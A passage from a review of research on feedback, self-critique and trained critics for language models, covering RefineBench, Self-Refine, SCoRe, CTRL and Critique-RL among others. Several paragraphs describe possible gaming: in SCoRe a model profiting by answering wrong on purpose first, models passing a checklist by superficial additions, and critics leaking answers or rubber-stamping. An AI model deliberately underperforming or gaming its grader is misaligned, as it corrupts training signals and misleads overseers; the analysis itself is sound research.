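In the last two conditions, the writer of the feedback also had a full worked solution for some of the sets. The prompt asked for the step that was wrong and for "how to get to the correct answer without revealing the answer". A filter then masked the final answer if it appeared in full, but it didn't mask the intermediate steps. In the $80 problem, the feedback could have given the rise as 25% of $60, or $15, as long as it didn't mention $75. So the experiment doesn't separate critique from correction, because it compares a verdict with a mixture of the two that could contain nearly everything except the result.

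The models did much better with the mixture than with bare verdicts. After ten rounds of feedback from GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick had solved 73.3% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a gain of 26.7 percentage points over bare verdicts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points. Llama 4 Scout gained 33.3 points on AIME and 13.1 on GPQA, and Llama 3.3 gained 26.7 and 6.6. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so Maverick's gain there amounts to eight problems.

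These scores include the stopping error, since only wrong answers went back for revision. But the models had ten attempts and the same stopping rule in every condition, so extra attempts can't easily explain why detailed feedback did better than a verdict.

Many errors remained despite the feedback. Jiang and colleagues reported first-attempt accuracy on AIME of 20% to 35% for the models other than Claude with extended reasoning. If Maverick started in that range and ended at 73.3%, then between a third and two fifths of its original errors remained after ten rounds of feedback. On the hexadecimal problems, no model exceeded 20% accuracy. Models usually improved most in the first two to four rounds, then more slowly. Jiang and colleagues also estimated the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the feedback it received, allowing for faulty feedback. The best models finished 15 to 25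 points below that estimate on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA.

GPQA questions have four options, so a model that eliminated one wrong option per round would be right by the fourth attempt without knowing any science. Yet after ten rounds of bare verdicts, Maverick's accuracy was only about 86%. Jiang and colleagues saw the same thing on other multiple-choice tests, where models kept returning to one or two options even after learning that these were wrong.

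OpenAI's o4-mini sorted the problems that the two Claude models still hadn't solved in four of the sets by cause of failure. Depending on the model and the set, it attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning that the Claude model failed to incorporate clear and accurate feedback. It attributed most of the rest to faulty feedback. These are shares of the problems left at the end, not of all the original errors, and for AIME that may be only a handful. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini on 96% of a sample.

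"Resistance" is a slightly misleading name because it covers a model that ignores good advice, one that misreads it, and one that understands it but lacks the skill to follow it. A model that returns to a rejected option seems to be ignoring advice, while one that fails at hexadecimal multiplication could easily lack the skill. The distinction matters for critique and correction because a clearer explanation might help a model that misreads advice but not one that can't do the arithmetic.

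Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations for the surviving errors, and none held up:

- **Overconfidence.** The average probability that a model gave to the tokens of its first answer did not predict whether it would later correct itself.
- **Familiarity.** In trivia questions, Wikipedia page views for the people and things concerned showed no consistent relation to how well Llama 3.3 did.
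- **Length of reasoning.** Problems that needed more steps were hardly more resistant to feedback.
- **Stubborn questions.** Different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone can't be the cause.

Making the models' answers more random from round to round helped little. It worked better to have the model generate 25 answers and for the researchers to discard any it had already tried. Part of the problem was therefore that models repeated old answers even though they could produce new ones. Even with this method, the models did not reach the ceiling.

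### Feedback from the marking scheme

An essay or a legal opinion can fail in several ways at once, and one comment won't cover them all. RefineBench has 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, the humanities and mathematics, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. Lee and colleagues gave 34 models up to five turns at each problem. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and an answer passed only if it met every criterion. In unguided revision, the model tried to improve its answer without feedback and could choose when to stop. In guided revision, it received the criteria that its last answer had failed.

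Unguided revision barely improved scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the test, went from 29.5% on the first turn to 31.3% on the fifth, and Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 20.8%. With guidance, they reached 94.7% and 98.4%. A list of failures was not enough for small models. Llama 3.1 8B passed 1.4% of the problems at first and only 30.1% after four rounds of guided revision.

The models that were best at solving the problems weren't always the best at using feedback. With guidance, GPT-5 rose from 27.5% to 79.0%, while o3-mini, an older and smaller model, rose from 19.5% to 98.2%. Lee and colleagues capped reasoning models at 10,000 tokens, which may have contributed to this result, but nobody has established the cause.

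In another test, two models received the entire checklist without being told which criteria they had failed. By the fifth turn, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 75.8% of the problems and Llama 3.1 70B passed 48.2%, compared with 94.7% and 69.7% when they received only the failed criteria. Most of the gain therefore came from being told what a good answer had to contain, and a smaller part from being told which criteria the current answer had failed. When Lee and colleagues gave feedback on only half of the criteria, the models did well on that half but still struggled with the other.

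Lee and colleagues say the checklist shows which elements need revision without specifying how to revise them. Whether it is non-directive depends on the criterion. "Does the answer apply the second percentage to the reduced price?" identifies a step and in effect gives the fix. "Does the answer conclude that the item costs $75?" is a full correction phrased as a question. Most of the problems came without a checklist, so Lee and colleagues had language models write one from a reference answer and then checked it by hand. This process could easily put parts of the answer into the criteria.

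Another problem is that the marker uses the same criteria to grade the revision. A model can pass by adding a sentence to satisfy each criterion it failed, without getting any better at judging what an essay needs. The guided scores are therefore good evidence that strong models from 2025 can follow specific instructions about their own answers, but much weaker evidence that those models can work out from a critique how to fix an answer.

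### Hints that withhold the answer

Tutors have a strong reason to keep the answer out of their feedback, because the student is supposed to find it. In *Automatic Generation of Question Hints for Mathematics Problems using Large Language Models*, Tonga, Clement and Oudeyer (2024) used language models as both student and teacher. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B played a high-school student. When the student model got an exercise wrong, a teacher model (GPT-4o or Llama 3 8B) wrote a hint, and the student model tried again.

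The hint had to be a question, be relevant to the exercise, follow its teaching approach, and not include any part of the correct answer. For the $80 problem, "Which price does the second percentage apply to?" would be allowed, but "Isn't 25% of $60 only $15?" would not, because it supplies part of the answer. The researchers repeated the hint and the revision ten times for each type of mistake. The score was the share of revisions that were still wrong, averaged over the types of mistake. A rate of 0.2 for one type means that two of its ten revisions failed.

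This measures a hint by what the student does with it, which is more useful than asking a judge whether the hint sounds helpful. Tonga and colleagues used it to compare nine prompts for the teacher. Seven included the student's wrong answer and focused on one aspect of it, such as the calculation or the method. The other two left out the student's work and asked for general hints. One of these general prompts, based on common mistakes in mathematics, was among the two prompts that most often gave the best results. In one exercise, with the models set to produce fairly predictable text, GPT-3.5 was still wrong 8% of the time after hints from the other general prompt, against 20% to 27% for the seven specific ones. This suggests that feedback can be effective without diagnosing the error, perhaps because a general hint improves the instructions for a second attempt.

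However, a teacher could also have scored very well by breaking the rule and revealing the correct answer, which was in its prompt. Llama 3 8B produced better results as a teacher than GPT-4o, a far more capable model, perhaps because its hints were simpler or because they gave more away. Tonga and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse the quality of the hints and say that doing so would be crucial. The study also used only four exercises, and on one of them GPT-3.5 was the only student that corrected itself after a hint.

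In a stricter version, researchers would search each hint for the result and the intermediate values, and a person would read a sample to catch hints that reveal them in different words. The researchers would also test hints written for a different exercise. If those worked nearly as well, most of the improvement would come from having a second attempt.

### What is left for the next problem

None of these experiments measures unaided performance. A larger sample or a better judge wouldn't fix this, because the feedback doesn't change the model's parameters.

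The ranking of feedback types by how much they improve revisions could even reverse in training. The fix did best in the experiment with planted errors, but it also left the model the least to work out. In fine-tuning, feedback that leaves more for the model to work out might teach it more, or it might lead to more wrong answers, which should not be used for training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to persist in training, but they tested only revision.

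Some parts of LLF-Bench come closer to testing whether a model can learn without any change to its parameters. Its versions of the multi-armed bandit, a game of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, shuffle the options whenever the game restarts, so remembering that the third option was best doesn't help. In its simulated household, each episode can bring a new task in a new house. A model that kept the earlier feedback in its prompt and did better in the new house would have learned something more general than an answer, at least while the feedback stayed there. The instructions in the poem task could serve a similar purpose, because a second model can use them without seeing the feedback behind them. A researcher could take an instruction developed on poems with seven syllables a line and try it on poems with nine.

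## A model's own critique compared with direct revision

Often nobody has checked the model's answer, so there is no outside feedback to give it. The model can still criticise its own work before revising it, but this takes an extra call. The extra call is justified only if the critique leads to a better revision than asking the model directly for a better answer.

A self-critique adds no outside information, because the model writes it using only the task, the answer and its own parameters, all of which it also has during direct revision. The critique can help by letting the model work through the problem before it starts rewriting, or by focusing it on one fault. It can also do harm by leading the model to fix a fault that isn't there.

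### Summaries with something missing

In an early study at OpenAI, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) compared a model's own critique with direct revision. The task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. In one example story, a quiet king turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game, and the revised summary added this.

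That critique is directive because it specifies what to add. Other critiques in the paper are local corrections (such as changing "principals" to "principles"), and some are only complaints that a sentence is irrelevant. So the experiment compares revising with and without a written comment, and doesn't separate critique from correction.

Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned five models of increasing capability on summaries, critiques, and revisions that addressed the critiques, all written by contractors. Each model learned to write summaries, judge whether a summary had a flaw, write critiques, judge whether a critique was helpful, and revise summaries with or without a critique. People wrote all the critiques in the revision training data, but in the tests the only critiques the models used were their own. Human critiques might have led to better revisions, since they were substantially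 more likely to be helpful than the best model's, but the tests did not measure this.

To train the model for direct revision, the researchers removed the critique from half of the revision examples but kept the revision that a person had written in response to it. The model thus learned to produce such revisions without a critique. This probably made direct revision stronger than a plain request to try again. Because critiques had already shaped the training, a tie between the methods would show only that a trained model can skip the critique when it revises.

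Neither method helped the smallest models much. With larger models, both produced revisions that were clearly better than the original summaries. Revising after a critique appeared to beat direct revision, but only if the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful, which takes more computation. When the model instead wrote eight direct revisions and kept the one it judged least likely to have a flaw, direct revision did about as well as revision with the best of eight critiques, and possibly better. Saunders and colleagues call the results somewhat noisy and conclude that critiques may not be competitive when both methods use the same amount of computation.

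### Harmful answers

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a training method that Anthropic built around self-critique. The goal was a model that would decline harmful requests and explain why, without people labeling which answers were harmful. Human guidance on harm came mainly from a short list of written principles, the "constitution".

In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model is then asked to identify how its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and it writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When asked to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advises against the hacking and mentions the legal risk. The model's critique is non-directive because it explains the fault without proposing new text.

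Bai and colleagues produced four successive revisions of the answer to each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random for each revision. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the prompts and the revised answers, leaving out the critiques.

The next stage used preference labels instead of critiques. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model chose the better one according to a principle. These choices replaced human preferences about harm, but people still supplied the preferences about helpfulness. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on both sets of preferences and used it for reinforcement learning, which made the fine-tuned model significantly more harmless.

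They also tested whether the critique was necessary by asking models of different sizes to revise directly. A reward model trained on human judgements of harm scored both kinds of revision. Smaller models generally wrote less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique first. For large models there was no noticeable difference, though revisions with critiques always scored slightly better. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, wrote critiques that were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. Even so, its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers.

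In this experiment, critiques helped the smaller models most, whereas with the summaries they helped only the larger ones. This may be because the tasks differed. The revision request in *Constitutional AI* already listed the kinds of fault to remove, so there was little left for a critique to find. A request for a better summary doesn't indicate that the video game is missing, and a small model may be unable to spot the omission.

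The result for large models is weaker evidence against critique than it looks. Bai and colleagues warn that high scores from this type of reward model are less reliable, and the best revisions get high scores, so the test could have missed a real difference. They also compared only the revisions, and didn't train a second model on direct revisions to see whether the critiques improved the final model.

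### Gains, losses and tools

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, reported much larger benefits from up to four rounds of self-critique and revision, with no extra training. GPT-4's refined dialogue replies beat its original ones in 74.6% of comparisons. But its accuracy on school mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues explain that the models couldn't reliably tell whether a solution contained an error. ChatGPT's feedback on mathematics was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

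They also compared the full method with two weaker versions on three tasks. In one version, the feedback was generic, such as a remark that the code should be more efficient. In the other, the model revised its output directly, with no feedback.

| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
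| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Specific feedback did best on all three tasks. However, the prompts asked for feedback that was "actionable", meaning that it should contain a concrete step towards a better answer. In one example, the feedback on a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to *n* is that the loop is slow and that the program should use the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2. That is very nearly a full correction. So the table shows that models revised better after working out a repair in writing, which is different from showing that they benefited from a diagnosis alone. (The score of 0 for sentiment is hard to interpret. It may mean that the model lost track of the task without feedback.)

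Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) were far more pessimistic in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in its prompt, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers stopped the process once the answer matched the answer key, which is the stopping error. In the other, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer. The questions came from GSM8K and from CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

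| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the key | Revised without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Every score that had risen with the answer key fell without it. Some of the drops are small. GPT-4 answered 200 questions from each test, so its drop on CommonSenseQA is only four questions. GPT-3.5's drop on the same test is much too large to be chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards a different one.

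The wording of the request mattered too. One of the prompts told GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answer, which assumes there are some, and a model that has to report a problem will often invent one. Meta's Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 43.5% on GSM8K after one round with a prompt to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% with a prompt to check whether the answer was correct.

Huang and colleagues also found that one of the gains in *Self-Refine* came mostly from the critique making up for a poor instruction. The task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the original prompt didn't make clear that the text had to include all of them. In the feedback step, ChatGPT was asked which ones were missing, and its coverage rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the first answer covered 81.8% of the concepts, and self-correction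 lowered this to 75.1%.

However, this study compared revised answers with first answers and didn't include direct revision. It shows that self-critique could damage the reasoning of 2023 models, but not that asking them for a better answer would have done less damage.

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) let the model check its answers with tools, using Google search for factual questions and an interpreter that ran the model's code for mathematics. The model wrote a critique based on what the tool returned and then revised its answer. On three sets of factual questions, this raised ChatGPT's scores, which measure word overlap with the reference answers, by an average of 7.7 points. Without search, the same procedure raised them by only 2.3 points, and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, gained almost nothing.

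Searching before answering did not account for the whole gain. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts, ChatGPT scored 52.9 when it searched while checking its answer and 50.2 when it searched while writing its first answer. On the other two datasets, the difference was about 10 and 12 points. But search results can contain the right answer, so the model often received something closer to a correction than a critique.

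The mathematics results fit this pattern less well. ChatGPT gained 5.7 points on GSM8K with the interpreter and 4.5 without it. On word problems about tables, it gained 14 points with the interpreter and 12 without. Most of the benefit therefore didn't come from the tool, and self-critique seems to have helped on a test where Huang and colleagues found losses. One difference is that the model was revising programs, where mistakes may be easier to spot than in prose. Another is that Gou and colleagues' critique prompts included worked demonstrations, so the second attempt may have started from better instructions than the first.

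### Training the model to revise directly

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used a method they call SCoRe to train Google's Gemini models to revise without writing a separate critique. Whether the model's first attempt is right or wrong, they tell it that there might be an error and ask it to correct any error and rewrite the solution.

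The untrained models are the baseline. They allow direct revision and self-critique to be compared on the same problems, which Huang and colleagues did not provide. Gemini 1.5 Flash attempted 500 competition mathematics problems from MATH, and Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote programs for the coding tasks in HumanEval. The last two columns give the share of all problems on which the answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

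| Test and method | First answer | Revised answer | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, direct revision | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| MATH, Self-Refine | 52.8% | 51.8% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval, direct revision | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| HumanEval, Self-Refine | 53.7% | 52.5% | 9.8% | 11.0% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

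On MATH, direct revision lowered accuracy sharply, while self-critique barely lowered it. Self-critique made the model much less likely to change correct answers to wrong ones, possibly because the model, like ChatGPT, tended to find nothing wrong. It didn't help the model fix more wrong answers. On HumanEval, direct revision did better, because self-critique led to slightly more fixes but more than twice as many new errors. These results don't support a general preference for either method in untrained models.

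Kumar and colleagues first fine-tuned models on examples of successful revision, which barely helped. One reason was that the examples contained the original model's mistakes, and the fine-tuned model made different ones. Another was that models learned to give their best answer first and then repeat it with few or no changes. Ordinary reinforcement learning also had this second problem. On the training problems, a model that gets everything right at the first attempt gets as much reward as one that learns to correct its mistakes, so the reward doesn't favor learning to revise.

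SCoRe therefore has two stages. In Stage I, the model earns a reward for a correct second attempt, and a strong penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. It can't succeed by improving the first answer, so it has to learn to change it. In Stage II, training rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second attempt is

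*r*₂ + *α*(*r*₂ − *r*₁),

where *α* is a positive number, ideally above 1. Suppose *α* is 2. Repairing a wrong answer then earns 3, keeping a right answer earns 1, staying wrong earns 0, and spoiling a right answer costs 2. There is a possible loophole here. With the reward for the first attempt included, a repair is worth 3 in total and two right answers only 2, so a model might profit from getting the first attempt wrong on purpose. There is no sign of this on MATH, where first-attempt accuracy rose by more than 7 points.

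After training, revision raised accuracy by 4.4 points on MATH and 12.2 on HumanEval. The MATH gain comes from 29 repairs and 7 breakages, which gives a standard error of about 1.2 points, so chance in the choice of problems is a poor explanation. Kumar and colleagues report the improvement over the untrained model as 15.6 points, because revision had previously cost that model 11.2. Most of this came from preserving right answers. Breakages fell by 14.4 percentage points, while repairs rose by only 1.2. (Repairs did become more likely for any given wrong answer, at 14.5% compared with just under 10% before.)

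A stricter baseline is a model trained with reinforcement learning only to answer once. It scored 61.8% on MATH at the first attempt, compared with 64.4% for SCoRe after revision, so learning to revise added 2.6 points but required roughly twice the output. Revision also helped with a larger budget of 32 solutions per problem. Voting among 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16, revising each one and then voting raised it by 10.5.

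### Whether the model can criticise itself silently

In one of the SCoRe examples, the model has to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first multiplies the numbers to get 192 and gives the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaces 8 with its remainder, 1, multiplies to get 24, and correctly arrives at 3, without mentioning what was wrong with the first attempt.

A visible critique is arguably redundant. The model that revises has the same parameters as the critic and is given the same text, so it should be able to act on any fault the critic could describe. The results for the largest models in *Constitutional AI* fit this argument, as do the gains from SCoRe.

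There is also some evidence that a written critique can leave out flaws the model can detect. Saunders and colleagues had models write two summaries and tested two ways of choosing between them. One used the model's own judgement of whether each summary had a flaw. The other used the model's critiques, with a person judging how serious and valid they were. The model's judgement picked better summaries, and its advantage did not appear to shrink in larger models. A model that revises directly might use some of what the critiques omit. On addition and reading comprehension, however, the critiques did better, perhaps because the researchers could check them against exact answers.

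The argument's weak step is assuming that the model can do all of this work without writing anything down. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing a critique lets it do more computation before it starts the revision. Bai and colleagues found that larger models were significantly better at choosing between two answers when they wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning also made the models overconfident, with probabilities near 0% or 100%. Bai and colleagues got better results by restricting those probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

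The distinction between critiquing a draft first and revising it directly is less clear for reasoning models, because they reason at length in writing before they answer. They can criticise and repair a draft within that reasoning, so asking for a separate critique may only make them repeat it. None of the older experiments used such models, so they can't establish whether a separate critique helps them.

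Two newer studies offer indirect evidence. Gemini 3 Flash repaired most of the errors planted by Don-Yehiya and colleagues when asked only to improve the answer, so strong recent models can find many ordinary mistakes without a separate critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely improved on RefineBench without guidance, but it mainly lacked information about what the marker wanted, which it could only have guessed at in a self-critique. Neither study compared direct revision with self-critique, so a critique might have caught some of the remaining errors.

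A researcher could test the argument by having one model revise the same answers with its reasoning on and off, with and without a separate critique in each case. Every condition would use the same total number of tokens. If the critique helped only when reasoning was off, it would be redundant for reasoning models. If it helped in both cases, reviewing a finished answer would have some value beyond that of reasoning.

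### Why people might want the critique anyway

People can read a critique even if it doesn't improve the revision. Bai and colleagues kept critiques in their main experiments partly because critiques might make the model's reasoning more transparent. They also thought this reasoning might help models notice subtler harms.

Saunders and colleagues measured how much a model's critiques help people check answers. Contractors looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight critiques from the model, and those with the critiques found about 50% more flaws. Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, and contractors found the intended flaw in 45% of these with help and 27% without. The critiques that contractors wrote with help were valid about as often as those they wrote alone (71% and 73%), as judged by the people who had written the misleading summaries.

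A reader can also inspect a direct revision by comparing it with the original. The comparison shows what changed but not why. In the $80 problem, a reader who sees "$20" become "$15" still has to work out which figure is right.

A critique may not give the true reason why the model changed its answer. The largest model in *Constitutional AI* often wrote inaccurate critiques and still produced better answers, so the improvement can't always have depended on the critique's content. It is safer to read a critique as a set of claims about the answer than as an explanation of the revision. If the model writes that line 2 takes 25% of the wrong price, a reader can check that in seconds, whether or not the model used the remark when it revised.

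## Training critics, and the effect of wrong critiques

A model told to revise will often act on a bad critique that a person could ignore. Developers can train a critic to write better critiques, but they have no reference critiques to grade them against, so they usually reward the critic for its effect. The critic comments on an answer, a second model with fixed parameters revises it, and the critic earns a reward if the revision succeeds.

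### Rewarding the critic for the revision

In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) trained a critic with 770 million parameters for GPT-3, a model more than 200 times larger. They first trained the critic to imitate example critiques, then used reinforcement learning. The tasks were to plan everyday activities, summarise one aspect of a story, and sort words alphabetically. For plans and summaries, the reward was the overlap in wording between GPT-3's revision and a reference answer. For sorting, the reward was higher when the revised list needed fewer changes to be correct.

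The sorting task shows why imitation wasn't enough. The example critiques described errors that a program had put into sorted lists, such as a missing word. GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly at first, but only 38.9% after revising with critiques from the imitation-trained critic. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the program's errors didn't match the ones GPT-3 made. Reinforcement learning exposed the critic to GPT-3's own errors, and accuracy after revision rose to 66.1%. Telling GPT-3 only to "Improve the answer" worked almost as well, at 65.9%.

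The critic had a clearer advantage on plans. Revisions that used its critiques scored 21.3 on one measure of overlap with the reference answer, compared with 15.5 for direct revision and 39.1 for revisions that used human critiques. The human critiques suggested a fix, so the highest score came from directive feedback. Overlap is a poor test of a plan, and a critic could raise it just by mentioning words from the reference answer.

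Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, used a stricter reward for programming. The critic earned 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 otherwise. In their method, CTRL, the critic and the reviser both began as Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters. In the first stage, the model wrote critiques with access to the test results, then learned to produce those critiques without seeing the results.

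In the second stage, the critic wrote eight critiques of the same program, and the reviser used each one to produce a new version. Training compared the critiques within the group, giving each the advantage

*A* = (*R* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *R* is its reward and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of the eight revisions pass, *μ* is 0.25 and *σ* is about 0.43. The two successful critiques get an advantage of about 1.7 and become more likely, while the others get about −0.6. If all eight pass or all fail, the critic learns nothing from that program.

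On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the results were as follows. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

| Source of the critique | Passed after revision | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (first answers) | 7.88% | – | – |
| untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |
| CTRL, first stage only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
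| CTRL | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| CTRL, five rounds | 16.24% | 9.21% | 0.85% |

The first-stage critic caused the reviser to break about 38% of the correct programs, and reinforcement learning cut this to about 11%. Nearly two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning came from breaking fewer correct programs, and the rest came from fixing more incorrect ones.

The trained critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger reviser, whose score rose from 20.6% to 23.0% after one round and 25.5% after five. But on LiveCodeBench, another programming test, GPT-4o did better with critiques from the untrained model (35.4%) than from the trained one (33.4%).

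### Why the critic has to learn to judge

A helpful critic must be able to tell right answers from wrong ones and give advice that leads to a repair. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Critique-RL* that rewarding a critic only for the result of the revision doesn't reliably teach it to judge whether an answer is right. They tried three such rewards on school mathematics, using a model with 3 billion parameters.

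| First answer → revision | Final answer right | Improvement | Mostly repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With the first two rewards, the critic became too cautious. It protected right answers but led to few extra repairs. With the third, it became too aggressive, leading to more repairs but not reducing the damage to right answers. Each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

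Some arithmetic helps explain the pattern. Suppose the reviser repairs half of the wrong answers that the critic flags, breaks 40% of the right ones it flags, and leaves the rest alone. If an answer has probability *q* of being wrong, the chance of a repair adds 0.5*q* to the expected reward for flagging it. Under the first reward, the chance of a breakage subtracts 0.4(1 − *q*), so flagging raises the expected reward only if *q* is above 44%. The second reward gives the same incentive, because it differs from the first only by a term for whether the original answer was right, which the critic can't change. Under the third, each breakage subtracts 0.2 instead of 1, so the threshold falls to 14%.

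The result of a revision is also a noisy signal about the critic's judgement. With the same reviser, 60% of false alarms do no damage, so the critic usually isn't penalized for them. It also receives no reward for half of its correct alarms, because the repair fails.

*Critique-RL* therefore begins with a stage in which the critic receives a reward of 1 if its verdict on the first answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of how the revision turns out. The second stage rewards both correct verdicts and successful revisions, and penalises the critic for moving far from its first-stage behaviour. *RefCritic* (2025) also combines rewards for accurate judgement and successful revision.

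The next table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH and AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. The results in the CTRL row come from Xi and colleagues' own application of that method to mathematics.

| Critic | MATH accuracy | Verdicts right | AQuA accuracy | Verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45.74% | – | 63.39% | – |
| trained by imitation | 51.84% | 67.59% | 59.45% | 68.67% |
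| CTRL | 53.86% | 71.42% | 64.96% | 71.66% |
| *Critique-RL* | 58.40% | 85.20% | 65.75% | 78.09% |

The evidence for rewarding judgement is stronger than the evidence for rewarding it in a separate first stage. When Xi and colleagues skipped the first stage for the smaller model but kept the reward for verdicts in the second stage, accuracy on MATH fell from 48.6% to 47.6%. Removing the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage lowered it to 47.3%, and skipping the second stage lowered it to 45.9%.

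*Critique-RL* improved the critic's advice as well as its judgement. When an answer key was used to decide which answers to revise, so that the critic only had to give advice, the smaller model reached 53.3% on MATH with *Critique-RL* and 50.2% with CTRL.

The main comparison lacks a condition in which the model revises without a critique, and one result suggests that this matters. On TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems, a reasoning model answered 21.6% of the questions correctly before revision. Accuracy rose to 29.8% with the imitation-trained critic, even though only 24.4% of that critic's verdicts were right, barely more than if it had approved every answer. The *Critique-RL* critic got 51.1% of its verdicts right, and accuracy reached 30.4%. Much of the gain on TheoremQA may therefore have come from having a second attempt. Extra attempts can't explain everything, though, because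 on MATH a model that Xi and colleagues had trained to answer directly scored 52.4% by voting among three answers, 6 points below revision with the *Critique-RL* critic.

### Does the critic end up writing the answer?

If a reviser copies whatever it is given, the most reliable way for a critic to earn its reward is to write the correct answer. Training could therefore teach the critic to write directive corrections, even if the developer wanted explanations.

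Xie and colleagues instructed the critic not to provide direct solutions, but their sample critiques are highly directive. In one problem, a program has to decide whether any circle of numbers could match a record of which neighbours are equal. The critique contains no code, but it supplies most of the method. It recommends a union-find structure, a standard way to track which items belong together, and describes how to process each pair and check for contradictions.

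Another critique advised checking every possible substring of a text, which is simple but slow. On the test that included this problem, 16.6% of programs timed out after revision with the trained critic, compared with 10.5% of first attempts. The trained critic also led to larger rewrites than self-critique did. On a scale where 1 means identical code, the average similarity between revised and original programs was 0.31 with the trained critic and 0.48 with self-critique. The larger rewrites are consistent with the critic proposing new methods, but they don't show whether the critic became more directive during training.

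None of the three papers reports how many critiques contained the repair. Akyürek and colleagues found that their critiques stayed mostly fluent and natural, which doesn't show whether they contained the repair. Xi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 600 critiques that had led to successful repairs. It rated 93.3% as high quality, but a critique that gave away the whole solution could also have earned that rating.

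A critic can only give away an answer that it can work out, so leaked answers are less of a problem on hard tasks. When it can work out the answer, it is acting as a second solver, and researchers should compare the results with those from having it solve the task itself. They could also remove the suggestions from each critique and give the reviser only the explanation of the fault. If most of the gain disappeared, it came from the suggestions. Short advice can still give away part of the solution. The critic's prompt in *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) allows only one or two high-level suggestions, but a single suggestion can name the right method.

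### Consulting a reference solution

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, deliberately made the correction part of the critique. Their method, SCRIT, addresses what they call "rubber-stamping", in which a critic approves faulty work without really checking it. In the $80 problem, a critic that reads "25% of $80 is $20" twice might accept the second use because the first was right.

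Tang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write the training critiques, giving it a correct solution alongside the one to assess. The model analysed the correct solution, then checked the other step by step until it found an error. It gave a verdict and wrote a corrected solution that kept the steps before the error. If the same model found any fault in the corrected solution, the researchers discarded the critique. They fine-tuned the model to produce the remaining critiques without seeing the reference solutions.

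About 51% of the critiques passed the check overall, including 92% of those for school mathematics but only 27% of those for olympiad problems. The filter therefore removed most of the critiques for olympiad problems, where a critic is most likely to need help.

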